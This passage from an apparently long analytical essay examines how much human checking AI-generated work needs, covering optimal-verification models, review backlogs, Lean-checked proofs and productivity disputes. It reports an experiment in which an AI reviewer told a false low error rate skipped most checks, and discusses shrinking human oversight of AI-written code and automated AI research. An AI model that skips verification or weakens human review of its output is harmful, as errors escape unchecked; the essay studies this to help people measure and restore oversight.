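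V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c

The three terms are the checking, the expected repairs and the expected cost of escaped defects. One more minute of checking finds an error with probability (q/κ)·exp(−V/κ), and each error found saves c − R minutes. The checker should stop when the next minute would save less than a minute on average. Solving for that point gives the best checking time:

V* = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

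If q is below the threshold q†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's worked case, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it is missed, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to AI systems of different quality.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape, per 100 drafts | Cost per draft, best check | Cost per draft, no check |
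|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.3 minutes | 0.85 | 28.3 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85 | 18.3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85 | 9.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85 | 5.9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Above the threshold, the checker always stops when the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%. A better AI lets the checker reach that point sooner, but the same share of drafts still goes out with an error until the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

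Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and the number of errors that escape. If the AI halved its error rate from 10% to 5%, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes, but just as many errors would escape. If the error rate stayed at 10% but each error took half as long to find, perhaps because the draft linked every figure to its source, the best checking time would fall to 7.9 minutes and half as many errors would escape. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on people.

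The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how large the loss from an escaped error must be to justify a given checking time. This may be more useful for research, where few groups know the size of that loss. The researcher with the 40-hour analysis checked for six hours and expected about half of such analyses to need five hours of repair. If she takes two hours on average to find an error, six hours of checking is right when an escaped error would mean a loss of about 85 hours. If the loss would be only 20 hours, she should have stopped after 2.6 hours, and if it would be 500, she should have continued for 9.6. Because the right checking time grows with the logarithm of the loss, a rough estimate of the loss is enough for planning.

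### Why over-trust looks fast

In Lijo's worked case, an AI makes an error in 20% of drafts, but the person checking them believes the figure is 2%, so she checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8. She also repairs fewer errors because she finds fewer, and her time sheet shows a saving of about 12 minutes per draft.

Meanwhile, errors escape ten times as often, in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The additional ones cost an average of 46 minutes per draft, so her 12-minute saving is really a loss of about 33.5 minutes. For someone who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and who still checks a little, the loss is

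κ·(m − 1 − ln m)

Too little trust wastes much less time than too much. Someone who assumes an error rate of 20% when it is really 2% checks for 11.5 minutes longer than necessary. The extra checking catches some errors, which saves part of that time, so the net loss is about 7 minutes. A group that is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

Over-trust could explain why the consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and were wrong more often on the task chosen to mislead them. They may also have checked little because little depended on their answers in an experiment, which would have been sensible under this model. Lijo notes that the published data can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told people the true error rate, could distinguish them.

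### Where the model breaks down

The model fits a one-page brief better than a research project. It allows at most one important error per draft and assumes that repairs never introduce new ones. It also leaves out false alarms, which take time without preventing any errors.

The rate of escaped errors was no longer constant when Lijo tried search curves on which errors become easier or harder to find as the check goes on. It also varies if the checker stops at the first error instead of reading for a fixed time. Then 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the AI errs 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so the better AI gives slightly worse results. The finding about over-trust depends less on the search curve. In 11 of the 12 comparisons Lijo ran with other curves, over-trust made the work both faster and less accurate, and in the twelfth it made the work neither slower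 nor more accurate.

A more serious problem for research is that checkers can't recognise some errors. Schwartz tended to agree with Claude's claims in fields he didn't know, and more hours of reading would not have given him the missing knowledge. The formula leaves this out, because it implies that enough time will reveal any error. If a checker can't recognise one error in five, an AI that errs in 10% of drafts will leave errors in at least 2% of the results, however long the check. In such a field, a more accurate AI does make the results more accurate.

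The model also assumes that the checker cares about all the time lost to an escaped error, but other people often lose most of that time. Suppose only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the checker. Her own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, so she has no reason to check an AI that errs in 10% of drafts. On average, she loses 6 minutes per unchecked draft and everyone else loses 54. A group can correct for this by setting the checking time itself, based on the total time lost.

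### When a group can stop checking

A group should drop review only if the error rate is below the threshold, and it can learn the error rate only by checking. Suppose it audits k drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^k. Once that chance falls to 5%, the group can rule out an error rate of q or higher with 95% confidence. This takes about 3/q audits, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

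To meet the 0.85% threshold, the group would have to audit exactly 352 drafts and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, the audits would take 117 hours. A system that errs in 0.5% of drafts is good enough to use unchecked, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If the group finds one error, it needs about 560 audits in total to support the same claim.

The audits have to cover the kind of task the group wants to stop reviewing, and they have to start again if the group switches to a new AI model. Even if audits of thirty research projects, which might be several years' work, find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Most groups will therefore never have grounds to stop checking whole projects. They might have grounds to stop checking small, repeated steps, such as copying figures from papers into a table, because there are hundreds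 of them and each takes minutes to audit.

### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Another AI system can do part of the checking. In October 2026, Lijo tested how such a reviewer decides how much to check. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error.

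When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half the reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. It almost never checked only some of the lines, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it checked every draft, and no finished brief contained a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for escaped errors.

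Skipping the check was reasonable given what the reviewer had been told, since 3% is below 4.5%. The reviewer was also no worse at recognising errors, and it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Adding a warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. When Lijo left out the error rate in another part of the experiment, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts. A group that uses AI reviewers should give them an error rate only if it comes from the group's own audits.

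The experiment was small and used one reviewer model whose instructions stated the costs, so it is not evidence of how people check. The errors were also artificial. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. At the stated prices, reviewing its real drafts wasted money. Having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the whole job.

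### Proofs that a computer can check

Research results can seldom be checked by looking up nine lines. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers, the agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two failures out of two are little evidence, but by the same reasoning as for clean audits, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is above 22%. At that rate, every result needs a full review by someone who knows the question.

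Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can do part of the review. A proof written in Lean passes only if a small program called the kernel can confirm that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this kind of program with AI models, which are statistical and can be wrong. An AI can make any number of bad guesses on the way to a proof, because the kernel will reject any false step. Checking for errors of logic therefore takes almost no human time.

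Until recently, people spent that time earlier, translating the proof into a formal language. Translating Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to The Indian Express. That is roughly 40,000 hours. In September 2026, Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who had led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself.

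Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the Riemann hypothesis did not already have a proof that people could read. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper.

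The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed a statement that the proof was correct. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the checks correspond to four questions Buzzard had published eight days earlier about AI-made Lean code. The table's answers come from Torres, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, which describes a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT.

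| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? | The code proves the statement that people had already written for Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Two comparison tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms |
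| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independently written checkers also accepted it |

Two of the independent checkers took only about 28 minutes and 3 minutes of machine time, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Some of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. A logical gap in the 17 million lines is therefore extremely unlikely.

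### What people still had to do

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people must check it. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done most of this checking in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the statement they wrote for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The paper was published more than a year before the proof, so they could not have shaped the definitions to suit it. After the announcement, mathematicians also used computers to confirm some of the proof's specific consequences for the distribution of primes, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems in those checks.

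Newer results don't always have this advantage. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on three additional assumptions, which are meant to be theorems from the literature. Compilation shows only that the result follows if those assumptions are true. Somebody still has to compare each one with the published theorem, so Root.cz does not treat the result as fully confirmed.

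Understanding the proof has taken people much longer than certifying it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments. On 23 November he admitted that he had been joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

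The proof soon became much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two new versions, one with about 300,000 lines and one with about 76,000. Within a day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had finished checking the shorter one. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his 265-page account of the ideas was still incomplete. AI largely wrote two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and around the start of December nobody had independently reviewed either in full. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the core of the argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents her note as the first accessible version.

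The time these mathematicians spend should be counted, mostly in the outsiders' subtotal. The total time for the proof is unknown. Alpöge's account covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, which would be around 240 hours of full-time work, and perhaps twice that for someone working longer hours because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seemed close.

The date the proof was accepted depends on the standard, and if a Lean check is enough, that date is 21 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and at least two years' wait after publication, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Most of the human hours fall between the Lean check and acceptance by the institute's standard. Under the Lean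 standard, a proof counts the same whether or not anyone can explain or teach it.

A rival proof shows how long it can take to check a proof by reading it. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models. AI can evidently shorten the search for errors in ordinary prose too. But it is easier to confirm reported problems than to confirm that there are none, so if the models had found nothing, somebody would still have had to finish reading the draft.

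### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October manuscripts are harder to check as a group, because only 300 of the remaining 719 have a Lean version of their main result. The three withdrawals came from a sign error in one manuscript, since the other two relied on a construction from it. An error like that would have made a Lean proof fail, provided the Lean proof followed the written one.

A Lean proof may not match the written proof it accompanies. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues argue that this is true of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, Torres reports. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can find a different route to the theorem and leave a flaw in the written version uncorrected. The theorem may still be true, but a reader who relies on the paper's method is using something nobody has checked. The long write-ups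 of the Riemann proof carry the same risk in reverse, because the Lean code is sound but the prose may not match it.

Running the Lean files takes little expertise. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, writes that he downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. This check doesn't establish whether each formal statement matches the claim in its manuscript. Buzzard noted on 12 November that, for many of these results, nobody had yet run the stricter tests of whether the code proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a kernel bug. Experts ran both tests on the Riemann proof within about a day, because it was famous and many of them dropped other work to look at it.

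Manuscripts without a Lean proof could take far more human hours to check than those with one. Suppose an expert needs two hours to compare a formal statement and its definitions with the claim in a manuscript, and 40 hours to referee a manuscript that has no Lean proof. The 300 formalised results would take 600 hours and the other 419 would take 16,760. Translating those 419 into Lean would remove much of that work if the AI did the translation and Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. Results in areas Mathlib doesn't cover would need new definitions, and a person would have to check each one.

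Even spending the two hours would not show whether a result is worth having. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express that Lean can separate valid steps from invalid ones, but that people can also use it to prove "junk" theorems. Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, says in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that he wants authors to explain what is new in a result and why it matters, and reviewers to judge whether it deepens understanding as well as whether it is correct. Reviewers who do that will spend more time on each paper, even when a computer has already checked its logic.

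Most of the recent claims have not reached that stage. By 30 November, the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs, according to a second-hand count in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* (Леви). The unconfirmed proofs included Anthropic's solution to a 47-year-old problem about whether some computations cannot be sped up, which Anthropic acknowledged no mathematician had checked.

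## When output grows faster than review

OpenAI's October manuscripts arrived in one batch, so each check reduces the backlog. In a laboratory that uses agents every day, new drafts arrive while people are still checking the old ones. Each project can show a net gain while the laboratory as a whole falls behind on checking, because all the projects depend on the same few people to do it.

### A small queue

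*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show how this can happen. It models a team that either does each task by hand or reviews an AI's draft. In its example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand. With AI, a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses. Those tasks come back for correction, which takes an average of 2 hours 20 minutes. The average task with AI therefore takes 51 minutes of human time (30 + 0.15 × 140), 15% less than by hand.

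If tasks arrive at random, the average time a task waits before anybody starts on it is

W = λ·E[T²] / (2·(1 − λ·E[T]))

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, E[T] is the average hours of human time per task, and E[T²] is the average of the squared hours. The product λ·E[T] is the team's load, the share of its time that the tasks take up. As the load approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

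The squared term gives extra weight to long tasks, which delay every task behind them. In the example, the term is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI, because most drafts take half an hour but a few take nearly three hours. The table applies the formula to a team that works 40 hours a week.

| Tasks per week | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
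| 30 | 99 minutes | 101 minutes |
| 36 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |
| 40 | No limit | 325 minutes |
| 44 | No limit | 825 minutes |
| 48 | No limit | No limit |

At 20 tasks a week, a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI, because AI saves nine minutes on the task itself but lengthens the wait by about as much. Above about 30 tasks a week, AI shortens the wait, because a team working by hand would be close to capacity.

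Each row compares the same number of tasks, but easier drafting tends to bring in more. Suppose the team used to do 30 tasks a week by hand, and colleagues send it 44 with AI. Each task takes less human time than before, but the average wait rises from 99 minutes to almost 14 hours. At 48 tasks a week, the team has 40.8 hours of work to do in 40 hours, so the backlog keeps growing. Reviews take only 24 of those 40.8 hours, so a manager who left out corrections would think the team was busy 60% of the time.

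A study of average time per task would report the same 15% saving in every row. Estimates for a whole organisation or economy often multiply such savings by the share of tasks that AI affects. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that this overstates the gain when rework shifts effort instead of removing it. The overstatement is larger if another team makes the corrections, because the first team then records only its 30 minutes of review and appears to have halved its time.

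Busy reviewers also have a reason to check less. Lijo's formula compares the time spent checking with the time an undetected error would waste, but in a queue, checking one task also delays every task behind it. In one case that Bartolucci and Vivo work through, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer. The reviewer's best response is to raise the cut-off for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so drafts between those two levels are no longer checked.

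The numbers in this model are illustrative, not measured. The formula adds correction time to the original task as if both happened in one sitting, so it poorly describes errors that surface months later. It also assumes that tasks arrive independently, but research often arrives in bunches before deadlines, which makes waits longer.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues review before somebody merges it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

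The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. After allowing for changes that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

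The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
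| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or the AI tools may have caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a gradual one. Programmers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and code that is merely hard to maintain may stay in place for years.

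The overall delay figure was also misleading. The 90th-percentile completion time for the company's merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and had fallen by early 2026. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes skipped this kind of review, which was still slower than before.

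### From code to finished software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and having a product people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI probably use it privately.

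With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The gains shrink in the same way for agents that work alongside the developer:

| Output | Increase with these agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
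| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Some of the gap may close with time, because the effect on releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks they measured. Releases may also contain more than they used to, which counting releases would not show.

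Use of new software did not rise with the number of new apps. By April 2026, Apple's App Store was gaining about 100,000 new apps a month, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before spring 2025. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them, and it isn't possible to tell which from these data.

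### How far this applies to research

All these measurements come from software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold in other fields. The same problem should arise wherever drafts become easier to produce while the number of people who can judge them stays the same. It may well be worse in research. A programmer can run automated tests and undo a bad change within minutes, whereas few people may be qualified to notice a wrong scientific finding, and others may build on it before they do. Mathematics with Lean proofs is an exception, at least for checking logic.

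The evidence applies most directly to AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and get fewer human review comments per line. AI may write wordier code, which would lower that rate even if people reviewed as carefully as before. But the paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

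In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up. The teams with the most to review may have been the first to adopt these tools, so this finding doesn't show that the tools don't help.

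### Anthropic's eightfold and fourfold figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the same bottleneck inside an AI laboratory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

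It also says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 40 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers merge them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition, but people can't rely on it to catch everything they miss.

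In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes the fourfold productivity gain claimed in Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Redwood points out that "productivity" has several meanings. People may mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work may be low-value tasks they did only because AI made them quick. A stronger meaning is that AI helps the company as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers a fourfold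 gain in this sense very unlikely and guesses that the true multiplier is about 1.55.

To show how much a real fourfold gain would matter, Redwood assumes that the speed of AI research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If staff worked four times as fast with the same computing power, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff would not speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If staff worked 1.55 times as fast, which is Redwood's own guess, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and changing the labour exponent to 0.3 or 0.7, which Redwood finds somewhat plausible, would change the 1.75 estimate to about 1.3 or 2.1.

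Redwood's figure is an outsider's low-confidence guess, and the size of the consequences doesn't prove that the gain is smaller. Redwood's stronger complaint is that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what the question meant. Anthropic doesn't mention Redwood in its June account, but it addresses some of the same points. It specifies that the poll was about projects people would have worked on anyway, and refers readers to a later report for the method. It also concedes that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate their gains. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

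The two estimates may differ because one describes the work AI speeds up and the other describes all work. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes people four times as fast at 47% of their work and doesn't change the rest, they become about 1.5 times as fast overall. Staff who were thinking only of the work AI speeds up could correctly answer four, even if the laboratory as a whole gained only about as much as Redwood guesses. The time records that Chan and colleagues propose could test this.

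### Finding the backlog in the accounts

A research group can check its own records for signs that output is growing faster than review. In this invented example, a group begins using agents heavily between January and June.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses submitted for review | 40 | 90 |
| Analyses accepted | 40 | 80 |
| Waiting at the end of the month | 6 | 36 |
| Median age of those waiting, in working days | 1.5 | 11 |
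| Hours spent on review | 40 | 48 |
| Review minutes per accepted analysis | 60 | 36 |
| Accepted analyses corrected within 60 days | 2 | 8 |

By June, the number of accepted analyses had doubled, while review time had risen by only a fifth. The backlog had also grown sixfold, which output figures alone don't show. If the group already relies on any of the 36 waiting analyses, it is also accumulating verification debt.

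The ages of the waiting analyses show whether reviewers are taking them in order, which the size of the backlog doesn't. About 4.5 analyses arrive each working day, so if they were, the oldest of the 36 would have waited about eight days and the median about four. The actual median is 11 days, so reviewers are leaving some aside, perhaps the hardest ones. A log of completed reviews would not show this, because it leaves out the analyses still waiting.

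Later corrections help to show whether review minutes fell because checks got easier or because reviewers rushed, provided the group allows the same 60 days for errors to appear in each month's results. Here the share of analyses that needed correcting rose from 5% to 10%, but those figures represent only two and eight corrections, so chance could explain the difference. The group should also have someone fully recheck a few randomly chosen analyses each month. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also having the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. People who approved work they didn't understand would struggle to explain it.

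Results that skip human review should be reported on a separate line, because the backlog can shrink when people stop checking, as the delays did at the company He et al. studied. He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more.

The group could have predicted the shortage by multiplying the number of analyses by the time each review should take. At January's 60 minutes each, June's 90 analyses needed 90 hours of review, and the group spent 48. It could find the other 42 hours, perhaps by moving people from producing analyses to checking them, much as Demirer advises software companies to do in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. If it can't, it should submit fewer analyses or decide openly which ones need only a lighter check.

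## Tracking human hours per result over time

Between January and June, the group in the last example cut its review time from 60 minutes per accepted analysis to 36. But review is only part of the human work, and figures from two months can't show a trend. To find out whether its agents need people less each year, the group has to track all the hours people spend, including those on failed attempts. Dividing the total by the number of accepted results gives hours per result, and dividing it by the unaided baseline for those results gives the human-time ratio.

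Hours per result requires only a time log and a count of results, so a group can use it even for work that nobody would have done by hand. The group can't use it to compare different kinds of work, because twelve hours is very little for a physics paper and far too much for copying one table.

The human-time ratio allows that comparison because it measures each result against the time it would have taken without AI. The group needs to keep the original baseline for each kind of work throughout the series, since staff who rely on AI may become slower without it. In a period with no accepted results, the group can't calculate hours per result or the ratio, and can report only the hours.

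### Keeping the periods comparable

A trend in human hours per result shows a change in the AI only if the group counts the same class of results in every period, applies the same acceptance standard, counts the hours spent on every attempt, including failed ones, and adjusts for changes in difficulty.

Suppose a research group takes 10 hours to do a small analysis by hand and 5 with AI, and 80 hours to do a large one by hand and 40 with AI. The AI and the staff don't change from one year to the next, but the group takes on more small analyses.

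| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small analyses accepted | 10 | 30 |
| Large analyses accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Human hours | 450 | 550 |
| Hours per result | 22.5 | 13.75 |
| Human-time ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hours per result falls by 39%, entirely because the mix of analyses changed. The human-time ratio stays at 0.5 because it weights each analysis by its unaided baseline.

That weighting is enough only when AI saves the same share of time on every kind of work. If the small analyses took 2 hours with AI and the large ones 64, the same change of mix would lower the ratio from 0.73 to 0.64. To prevent this, the group can calculate a ratio for each kind of analysis and apply it to the first year's mix in every later year. The overall ratio is then 0.73 in both years. Statisticians use a similar method when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

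The standard for accepting a result can change without anyone deciding to change it, for example when reviewers stop recomputing the main numbers. A written standard makes this easier to notice. A group that wants a new standard should apply both the old and new standards to the same outputs for one period, so that readers can see how much of the next change in hours per result comes from the standard.

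Projects that run from one period into the next cause another error. Suppose each project takes 20 hours, half in the quarter when it starts and half in the following quarter. A group starts 10 projects in winter and 20 in spring. In spring it spends 300 hours and accepts 10 results, which looks like 30 hours per result although no project took more than 20. Assigning all of a project's hours to the quarter in which it started removes this error, but each quarter's figure then stays provisional until the group has accepted or abandoned every project it started that quarter. The group also needs to set a date after which a dormant project counts as abandoned, because otherwise some failures might never be counted.

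The figure for a single period is unreliable when it is based on few results. With ten accepted results, one failed project of 100 hours adds ten hours per result. A group should publish the number of attempts with each figure and wait for several periods before it claims a trend.

### Reporting steering and verification separately

In this invented series, all the results belong to the same class, and each would have taken about 50 hours by hand. The human hours per result include time spent on failed attempts. When a check finds an error, the agent repairs it, so there is no line for human rework.

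| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted results | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steering hours | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Verification hours | 100 | 280 | 320 |
| Steering hours per result | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Verification hours per result | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Hours per result | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Human-time ratio | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Total hours per result fall to a third of their starting level, while steering hours fall to a tenth. The total alone obscures much of the growth in the agents' autonomy, because verification's share of the hours rises from a third in the first period to four fifths in the last. Verification hours per result rise in the second period, which could happen in practice if people stopped following the work as it progressed and had to reconstruct it from the finished output.

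Verification time should also fall more slowly than steering time. In Lijo's model of checking, each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens the optimal checking time by the same amount. If an average error takes two hours to find, each tenfold drop saves 4.6 hours. An AI could therefore make far fewer errors and still leave people with hours of checking for each result.

Suppose the group cuts verification in the third period from 320 hours to 80 and still accepts all 40 results. Hours per result fall from 10 to 4, and the human-time ratio from 0.2 to 0.08, though nothing about the AI has changed. If steering and verification time are reported separately, readers can see that steering still takes 2 hours per result and that the whole drop came from checking less.

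The same model gives a rough estimate of how many errors are missed. If finding an error takes two hours on average, a reviewer misses about 2% of errors in eight hours of checking and about 37% in two hours. If half of the 40 outputs contain an error, the number of flawed outputs accepted rises from less than one to about seven. If eight hours was the right amount of checking before, two hours would be right only if errors had become about 20 times rarer or the loss from missing one had become about 20 times smaller.

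### Fan-out in robotics

Robotics researchers developed a similar measure when they wanted one person to control several robots. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time it keeps making acceptable progress after its user stops paying attention. They set this against interaction effort, which is roughly the time the user needs to understand the robot's situation, plan what it should do next and give the command. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, is then

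fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Suppose a robot travels in a given direction until it meets an obstacle. If it runs for eight minutes between stops and the user takes two minutes to redirect it, its fan-out is (2 + 8)/2, or 5, and each robot takes up a fifth of the user's time.

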